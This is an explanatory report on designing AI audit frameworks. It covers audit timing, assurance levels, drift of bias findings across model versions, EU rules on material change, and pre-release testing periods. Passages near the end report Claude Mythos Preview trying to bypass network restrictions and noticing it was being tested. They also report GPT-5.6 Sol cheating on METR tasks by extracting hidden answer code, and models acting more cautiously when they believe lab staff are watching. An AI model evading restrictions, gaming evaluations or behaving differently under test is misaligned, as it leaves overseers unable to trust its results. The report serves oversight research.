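# Designing an AI Audit Framework: Timing, Frequency, Metrics, Evidence and Reporting

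## What an AI audit is and what its framework must settle

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated requirements. Someone who is not responsible for the system carries it out. The practice comes from older fields. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that finance, health care and education all accept auditing as a way to demonstrate good management. Auditing AI is much newer, although New York City already requires it for some hiring tools and Illinois will require it of the largest AI developers from 2028. An audit framework is the set of rules that makes separate audits comparable.

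Suppose a retailer receives 6,000 job applications a year and buys software that reads each one and scores it from 0 to 100. The retailer invites everyone who scores above 80, about 600 people, to an interview. Its policy requires a recruiter to look over every rejection before it goes out.

In an audit of this arrangement, the retailer is the auditee, the company or body under audit. The requirements the auditor applies are the audit criteria. They can come from a law, a published standard or the auditee's own policies, as ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sets out. Here one criterion is the retailer's own rule about recruiters. The recruiter's check is a control, meaning a procedure or technical safeguard that should prevent or catch a failure. Suppose the auditor draws 200 rejections at random and finds a record of a recruiter's check for only 150. The conclusion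 that the retailer does not meet its rule, together with the evidence for it, is a finding.

Whoever receives the report, perhaps the retailer's board or a regulator, also has an interest in that finding. So do the applicants, who bear the consequences of the tool's mistakes and cannot check it themselves.

### How an audit differs from other checks

An evaluation measures something, such as how often the top scorers turned out to be good employees when the software vendor runs its tool on 1,000 old applications. An auditor might use that figure or repeat the test, but would also have to check whether the result meets a criterion and whether the retailer uses the same version of the tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit can involve both. Hiring outsiders does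 not turn an evaluation into an audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessors who mainly provide a developer with expertise or extra staff and do little to test its safety claims.

Monitoring is automated checking between audits. The retailer could count invitations every day and have the software raise an alarm when the number drops. An alarm shows that something changed, but a person still has to work out whether the change breaks a rule.

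Certification, if it happens, comes after the audit. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) summarises one procedure in which the auditor sets the scope, collects documents, verifies the evidence and publishes a report, with certification as a separate last step.

An incident investigation starts from something that went wrong and works backwards. If the tool rejected every applicant from one town for a week, an investigator would try to find out why, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. The agreed scope limits what an investigation can establish. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, published an independent investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight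 and Governance* (2026), the three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. They could establish a good deal about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI's training practices were sound, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose during training.

### Who audits, and what they examine

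ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee. In a first-party or internal audit, a retailer's own audit department examines its hiring process. In a second-party audit, the retailer examines its software vendor. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines the auditee, for instance to certify it or to check that it obeys a law.

Internal auditors have better access to a company than external auditors do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that reports directly to the board, so that managers cannot easily pressure it. The department has unrestricted access to company information, which allows deeper and more continuous checking than most outsiders can manage. However, Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies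 run them in different ways and rarely share the results. Brundage and colleagues also consider internal audit, on its own, too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

An outside auditor can lose independence too. If the retailer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested pooled industry funding as one remedy. Another is a rule under which auditees "can pay but not select" the auditor, as MINT Research reports.

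Auditors also have to decide how much to examine. An audit of the model would cover only the scores. An audit of the system would cover the cut-off of 80, the program that extracts text from CVs and the screen on which recruiters see rejections. An audit of the organisation would examine who may change the cut-off and what happens to complaints. Each can miss problems that another would find. For example, the scoring may be fair while the text extractor garbles any CV laid out in two columns.

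Gomez and colleagues compare the three on cost and durability for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost a lot and their results go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and their results last longer. Brundage and colleagues argue for treating the whole company as the main unit, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a developer might control its public product well while an internal tool with wider permissions goes unexamined, or secure its public interface but leave the model itself easy to steal.

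That argument is strongest for a developer with dozens of models. For a retailer with one hiring tool, auditing the system and the people who run it may be enough. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has roughly that scope. It combines interviews about each person's responsibilities with a rubric that grades both the development process and the results.

### Five choices that depend on one another

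Once it is clear who audits and what they examine, a framework has to settle five things:

- timing: when in a system's life an audit happens
- frequency: how often auditors repeat it
- metrics: what they measure
- evidence: which records the auditee and the auditor keep
- submission: who receives the report, in what form and by when

A poor choice on one of these can undermine the other four. Suppose an auditor visits the retailer every March, compares the share of applicants invited from each demographic group over the past year, and sends the regulator a report within 30 days. Those choices are sensible, but if no rule requires the retailer to keep records and it deletes rejected applications after a month, the auditor can't calculate the shares for most of the year.

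On the day of the audit, the files hold all 600 of the year's invitations but only about 450 of its 5,400 rejections. An auditor who divided 600 by 1,050 would wrongly report that the retailer invites 57% of applicants, when the true figure is 10%. Using only February, the last month, with about 50 invitations and 450 rejections, gives the right overall rate, but 50 invitations split among several groups leave too few in each for a firm comparison. The regulator still receives the yearly audit on time, but it effectively covers only February, so if the retailer raised its cut-off in September, nobody can work out whom the change shut out.

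### How much confidence an audit gives

An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion is meant to give, which determines how much evidence the auditor needs. Readers need to know the level because an auditor could write "no problem found" after three days of reading policies or after three months of testing records. Auditors in other industries commonly distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026, with each level adding to the access auditors have at the one before.

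| Level | Length | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
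| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
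| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several colluding parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs across all infrastructure that reveal later alteration; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and copies with the safeguards removed | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

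The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor bases conclusions mainly on evidence gathered directly, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor no longer assumes honesty, but relies on the monitoring working as intended. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against a company with ample resources and a strong wish to cheat, and the proposal borrows from how arms control treaties are verified.

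Similarly, at the retailer, reading the policy on recruiters' checks gives weak assurance, while sampling 200 rejections and interviewing the recruiters gives more. Neither would expose a manager who had fabricated the records of those checks. To rule that out, an auditor needs access to the software that creates the records.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, with costs ranging from hundreds of thousands of dollars per engagement to several million a year. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they marked both dates as uncertain. Even AAL-1 audits were new, and they counted among the first METR's review of a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the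 risk of sabotage by its models. They conceded that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

Secrecy is one obstacle to the upper levels, because developers guard their models and evaluators guard their test questions. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with AVERI and other partners that tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. But MINT Research reports that the partners could not inspect all of the code, and that Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running, so the evaluators still had to trust Google in part. The trial also involved only one small model on a single chip.

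Completeness is a harder obstacle. At the upper levels, an auditor must be confident that the company has left out nothing important, but a sealed test of one model cannot show that the company has no others.

### Whether to standardise now

Auditors currently decide mostly for themselves how to audit AI. Brand and colleagues find no unified global approach and no standard procedures, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes checks on AI as fragmented and largely ad hoc. In *Recommendations for a Global AI Auditing Framework* (2024), published by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a 16-member expert panel went further, stating that current audits rarely involve independent auditors or provide sufficient evidence.

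A standard framework would make results comparable. If one auditor counts everyone who opened the retailer's application form and another counts only those who finished it, they will report different selection rates for the same tool, and a regulator cannot use such figures to rank two employers. Common rules would also make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Without them, the retailer can ask three firms how they would count applicants and hire the one with the most favorable method. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers and outside assessors of frontier AI usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and they expect standard terms to curb this kind of shopping. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) warns that separate national efforts are likely to produce overlapping rules.

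The case against fixing a framework early is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the things that matter most. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, says it remains "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably capture what assessors want to know. Writing today's tests into a rulebook could preserve their flaws for years, while the systems change within months. Companies would also learn to pass the tests without necessarily making their products safer.

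Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that rigid standards encourage box-ticking and that loose ones let auditees pick the opinion they want. They would fix the goals and let the methods change, leaving auditors free to choose their own metrics and to widen an inquiry partway through. But auditors who use different metrics produce results that nobody can compare, which is some of the problem that standards are meant to solve. To address this, they propose an oversight body that inspects the auditors' work, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of listed companies in the United States.

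The objection to early standards applies mainly to metrics. Regulators can now set rules that don't depend on unsettled questions about measurement, such as requiring the retailer to keep rejected applications until the next audit or setting a deadline for sending the report. A required test of fairness or of dangerous capabilities does depend on those questions, so it needs a date by which someone must revise it.

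## What an audit finding describes and when it expires

Suppose the vendor of the retailer's hiring tool rents a large language model from a provider, such as OpenAI or Google, instead of training its own. The tool sends each application to the model over the internet, calling the model by name. In March, an auditor runs 1,000 sample applications through the tool and finds that equally qualified men and women get the same scores.

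That finding describes the model the provider offered under that name in March, with the instructions the vendor sent it. It is evidence about June only if the model and the instructions are still the same, or if the changes don't affect the scores. The retailer can ask the vendor about the instructions, but the provider decides when the model changes, and the retailer and the vendor may not find out when it does. If a change at the provider lowered every score by two points, and 90 of the 600 applicants above the cut-off of 80 had scored 81 or 82, the retailer would invite 510 people instead of 600.

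A finding is a claim about one version of one system on one date, and how long it stays true depends on who can change the system. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model without changing the model itself. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider withdraws the model or replaces it with another. For example, since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

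### The same audit a year later

To see how long a finding lasts, Facchini repeated one bias audit on models from five providers (OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic). The prompt told each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning start-up, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name and university varied. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. Each name was paired with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and a less prestigious one in each of the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology), which made 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, for a total of 248,400 calls over 13 months.

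By the second date, three of the four models from 2025 were no longer available. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 for the study, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name.

GPT-4.1 received identical prompts in 2025 and 2026, but its preferences changed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. In 2026 the gap was €12,966, or 0.37 standard deviations. Its preference for French names over white American ones, which was 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared. Five weeks later the elite-university gap was 0.38 standard deviations, almost the same as in September.

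Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect had clearly changed once Facchini allowed for making nine comparisons and for the calls using only 36 names. An auditor who instead treated all the calls as independent would report a real drop in the elite effect.

The cause is unknown. OpenAI says in its documentation that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change a model's output, which would be version drift. But Facchini kept no record in 2025 of which model had answered, so a silent replacement is also possible.

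Facchini then compared the four original models with their successors. All four successors also favoured elite founders, but each differed from its predecessor across the nine effects taken together. DeepSeek's changed most. Elite founders' advantage in how often they were funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the extra amount they received when funded fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by more than two thirds. The average gap across all founders, including those who got nothing, had more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055.

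Three of the four comparisons span a year, so they mix the effect of the new model with anything else that changed in between. Facchini tested only the OpenAI pair on the same day, and the difference in the elite effect between those two models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study covers just one kind of decision, and Facchini settled on the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. The study also does not show that the models were unfair, since an elite degree is not a protected characteristic and might justify some premium. Facchini chose to track the elite effect because it was large enough to follow over time.

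### How much warning providers give

Customers could plan for these changes if they had enough notice. Facchini read the providers' public documentation and contracts in October 2026 and found that none promised a full year's notice. In New York City, by comparison, an employer can rely on one bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

| Company | Stated notice | What happened to models in the study |
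|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available, with no retirement before September 2027 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days when it redirects a name to another model | Published only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

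OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether either reason applied. Providers can edit these policies at any time, and none of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, which Facchini could not see.

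### Evidence anchoring

Facchini explains the results with a theory of evidence anchoring, which depends on where the audited property comes from and who controls changes to the model. A property may belong to a single model, such as a flaw no other model has, or to a class of models, such as a bias they all pick up from similar training data. Either the organisation that has to answer for the system controls changes to the model, as a bank does when it runs an openly released model on its own servers, or an outside provider does.

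An ordinary audit works well enough for the bank because the bank decides when its model changes and can arrange a new audit. Auditing is harder when a bias is shared by a whole class of models and an outside provider controls the model in use. Facchini predicts that the bias will then survive a change of model while the evidence about the old model expires, and that neither the organisation nor its regulator will be able to tell when. The organisation will still have to answer for the current model, but its evidence may be about an earlier one.

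The prediction that the bias would persist was largely accurate. The elite effect was positive in all 16 runs with the language-learning pitch. In October 2026 Facchini tested six models on that pitch and five others, from accounting software to second-hand children's clothes. The effect was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and statistically significant in 33.

Mistral's models are a harder test of the claim that the evidence expires. The 2025 model gave elite founders €24,084 more and its successor gave them €19,691 more, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet in standard deviations the effect rose from 0.23 to 0.51, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. If a regulator had capped the gap at €25,000, both models would pass, and the conclusion from 2025 would still be right a year later. With a cap of 0.5 standard deviations, the old model would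 pass and the new one would fail. Facchini's theory therefore needs to add that whether a change of model overturns a conclusion can depend on the audit criterion.

The elite effect in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks, but it also varied within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini reads this as instability in the model rather than drift that made the earlier finding expire, and one run of such a model is too imprecise to show whether anything has changed. GPT-5.6 Sol also produced the only combination in which the elite effect vanished, so a future model could break the pattern.

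Facchini suggests either auditing a provider's successive models as a class or requiring providers to give notice, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model behind each response. Auditing the class could support a lasting warning that investors who use these models should expect a preference for elite graduates, but only a test of the model in use today could show that it meets a numerical limit.

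### Findings with conditions attached

An auditor can state in the report what must stay the same for a finding to hold. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list these validity conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model, together with criteria for when a change requires a new evaluation. Under this arrangement, which they call live certification, the company keeps a current record of the conditions and tells the auditor about planned changes. If a condition fails, the certificate drops to a lower status until someone has reviewed the change. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change must apply to have its approval amended.

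For the retailer's finding about men and women, the conditions might be that the tool uses the same named model and the same instructions, and that the retailer uses it only for shop-floor jobs. Suppose the provider announces in June that it will retire the model in September. The finding still holds, but the vendor now knows when it will lapse. When the vendor switches to a new model in August, the finding goes under review. The separate finding about whether recruiters check rejections doesn't depend on the model, so it stands. Because the conditions are attached to each finding rather than to the whole report, one software update does not void all the findings.

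Conditions are useful only if someone can tell when they fail. Between September and October 2026, the elite effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 while the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini can't say whether this was a lasting change or noise, but a certificate that depended only on the name would have stayed valid either way. The retailer needs a condition on behaviour as well as a record of which model version answered. It could periodically rerun the same 200 of the auditor's test applications and review the finding if the average score for men or women moves by more than two points. The test must stay fixed, or nobody can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

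### What counts as a material change

Validity conditions need to define material change, a change large enough that an earlier finding may no longer hold. The EU AI Act has a related concept, substantial modification, which applies to high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Before selling such a system, its provider (here the retailer's software vendor) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Under *Article 3*, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

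The Act's wording is inconsistent. *Recital 128*, on the same European Commission site, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas the definition in Article 3 requires an actual effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for hiring tools to 2 December 2027 but did not change the definition. It applies a third test to systems already on the market by then, which have to comply only after a "significant change to the design".

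*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the definition to a retailer that uses a tool to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, that is probably a substantial modification. It is unclear whether the same is true if the retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off on the vendor's own settings screen, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. The answer depends largely on which changes the original assessment anticipated, so vendors have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

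American rules for medical devices show one way to limit that. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then retrain its software without a new application if it follows the plan and the result meets criteria fixed in advance. EU law is less settled. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Commission has not yet said whether a provider has "foreseen" drift if it knew how far a system might move but not in which direction.

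Some definitions depend on how a developer made the change. Under the EU's criterion for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify changes by technique. They count new standing instructions or light retraining as insubstantial, and heavier retraining or training on human feedback as substantial. These tests are fairly easy to apply, but they can miss changes with large effects. For example, the retailer's vendor could add one line telling the model to prefer applicants without career gaps. This would require no training, but it might shut out many parents.

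*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) would count any change to a system's recorded configuration, and would give each claim a confidence level and an expiry date. Counting any recorded change would catch the line about career gaps, but also a corrected spelling mistake, and it could miss a change at the provider that doesn't appear in the record.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that a system remains the same system only while it keeps its function, its standards for working properly and its performance against them. Ferrario gives the example of a tool that sorts emergency patients by priority. Its vendor retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy holds steady, but doctors find that the explanations no longer help them. An accuracy test would not detect this problem, but under Ferrario's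 criteria the tool is a new system unless the vendor specified the changes in advance. The drawback is that someone has to measure performance against every standard and decide how much decline is too much.

There is no agreed threshold for how much a model's behaviour must change for the change to count as substantial. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of an update after which a model recommended urgent care in 10.8% of cases, down from 29.0%. The EU AI Act contains no figure for judging such a drop. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) shows that the Act's technical documentation requirements leave providers to explain how they separate relevant changes from minor ones. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

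A universal threshold is hard to set partly because the same shift can be good or bad. The drop in urgent-care recommendations might endanger patients or correct an overcautious model, depending on how many of them needed urgent care. Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI auditing has no agreed equivalent of the materiality thresholds used in financial auditing. Random variation also makes a universal threshold hard to set, because a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations would repeatedly trigger false alarms for a model as erratic as GPT-5.6 Sol.

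A change to one system may also affect another that nobody has modified. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor recalibrates a tool that rates patients' risk before surgery, as its approved plan allows. Another vendor's ward alarm alerts staff based on those ratings, and it may now be working outside its tested range.

If the threshold for a new audit is too low, vendors may put off improvements to avoid another assessment. If it is too high, small changes can add up. Suppose only a shift of at least five points counts as material. Six updates of two points each, all in the same direction, would move the result by twelve points without triggering a new audit. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. Auditors could also compare each new version with the one they audited rather than with the one just before it.

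Even without a universal number, an auditor can set a retesting threshold for each finding based on how close the result was to the limit. Under the €25,000 cap imagined earlier, the Mistral model's gap of €24,084 was only €916 below the limit, which is within measurement error, so almost any change to the model would justify a new test. A model with a gap of €5,000 could change much more before it needed a new audit.

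## When in a system's life to audit

Before anyone uses the retailer's hiring tool, an auditor has little evidence about it, but the vendor can still change almost anything. A year later, the auditor can examine thousands of real decisions, but many people the tool wrongly rejected will have taken other jobs. Choosing when to audit means weighing how much evidence the auditor will have against how much the company can still fix. An auditor could examine the hiring tool at any of seven points.

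| Audit point | Evidence by then | What can still change | What the auditor cannot yet see |
|---|---|---|---|
| During development | Training data, design documents, early test scores | Almost everything, including whether to build the tool | How the finished tool scores anyone |
| Before internal use (the vendor tries it on its own hiring) | A working version and a list of what it may access | Its permissions, its safeguards and who may use it | How it behaves over months of work |
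| Before release | A nearly final version, full test results, instructions for customers | The model, the suggested cut-off, the launch date | Real applicants, and how recruiters react to the scores |
| At release | The exact version and settings that customers get | The settings and the number of first customers | Rare faults |
| In use | Real applications, scores, invitations and complaints | Future decisions; past ones only case by case | How well the rejected applicants would have done the job |
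| After an incident | Records of the failure | Its cause, and the remedy for those affected | Anything the software did not record |
| At retirement | The tool's whole history | Which records survive, and what the replacement must do better | How the model would answer a new question, once the provider withdraws it |

Developing a frontier model can produce plenty of evidence for an audit. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut its task in about 0.05% of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. An auditor who arrives just before release can learn of such attempts only if the developer looked for them and kept the transcripts.

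An audit at release can be short, because its main purpose is to confirm that customers get the version someone tested. Nobody outside OpenAI's own testing programme could confirm this for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that outside testers in that programme had confirmed the fix. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could not properly check the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

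Retirement is easy to overlook as a time to audit. If an applicant sues the retailer after the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can run the application through it again. A final audit could repeat the standard tests and check that the retailer has saved its records.

### The argument for auditing before release

The argument for putting the main audit before release has four premises:

1. Some harms are hard to reverse once a system is in use.
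2. Tests before release can reveal at least some of the faults that would cause them.
3. The developer can fix those faults more cheaply before launch, and has more reason to, because it wants to launch.
4. If the findings are bad enough, the developer or a regulator will delay or restrict the release.

If all four hold, an audit before release can prevent harm that a later audit could only document. Suppose one in ten of the retailer's applicants sends a two-column CV, which the tool garbles. The retailer receives 500 applications a month, so an audit six months after launch would find the fault only after it had affected about 300 people.

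Mythos Preview provides some support for the second and fourth premises. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and the company then gave it only to a few partners, for defensive work. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and it notes that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

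The fourth premise is weakest where access is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex responded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* interprets this more mildly as a single decision, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before. On either interpretation, AISI had no leverage over the release.

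### The EU's check before sale

The conformity assessment under the EU AI Act is a compulsory check before release, and who carries it out depends on the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own product without an outside body. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, reproduces the steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation.

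This is a self-assessment rather than an audit, because the company responsible for the tool also checks it. The Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for some biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards or if none exist. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

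The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone the rules for hiring tools and the other high-risk uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready on time.

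Some tools may never go through the assessment, because systems already on the market are exempt as long as they are unchanged. A vendor that lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool for years without an assessment. If a private employer buys that tool, an audit during use may be the only check on it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

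### How long outside testers get

The first objection to relying on audits before release is that launch dates leave too little time for them. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the testing periods that developers and testers have made public, then spot-checked the results. These periods may not be typical, because many other models had outside tests of undisclosed length.

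| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
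| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods. None of these evaluations lasted that long. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest, since METR received its first version of the model four weeks before the launch.

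Short access limits what testers can conclude. Apollo Research, a safety lab, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Total hours of testing can also be a misleading measure. Anthropic said that government and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across the board (Quartz, 2026). Fifty people working full time would put in 2,000 hours in one week, but a week is too short for an experiment that takes a month to build.

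More time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, with length measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested this way, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded the attempts that involved cheating.

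METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on its confidential information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

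One reply to the objection is to set a minimum testing period in law or in the audit contract. But developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers who start earlier may examine a version that nobody will use, as METR did with GPT-4.5. A framework can schedule several weeks of testing on a nearly final version, then a brief audit at release to check what has changed. Auditors can examine matters that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a launch, at any time of year.

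### What tests before release miss

A second objection is that tests before release cannot observe real use, and some faults are too rare to show up in them. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. If a fault appears in one response in 10,000, a test of 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 responses.

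Models may also behave differently under test. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to staff of an AI lab. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

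Developers can answer part of this objection by making tests more like real use. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic ran it on a week of requests employees had made to its coding agents. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of OpenAI's observations of misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol came from a similar "deployment simulation". EU law allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, subject to safeguards. The retailer could run a new tool on live applications for a month while recruiters decide without seeing its scores. That would expose the garbled CVs without anyone losing an interview, but it would not show whether recruiters stop using their own judgement once they see the scores.

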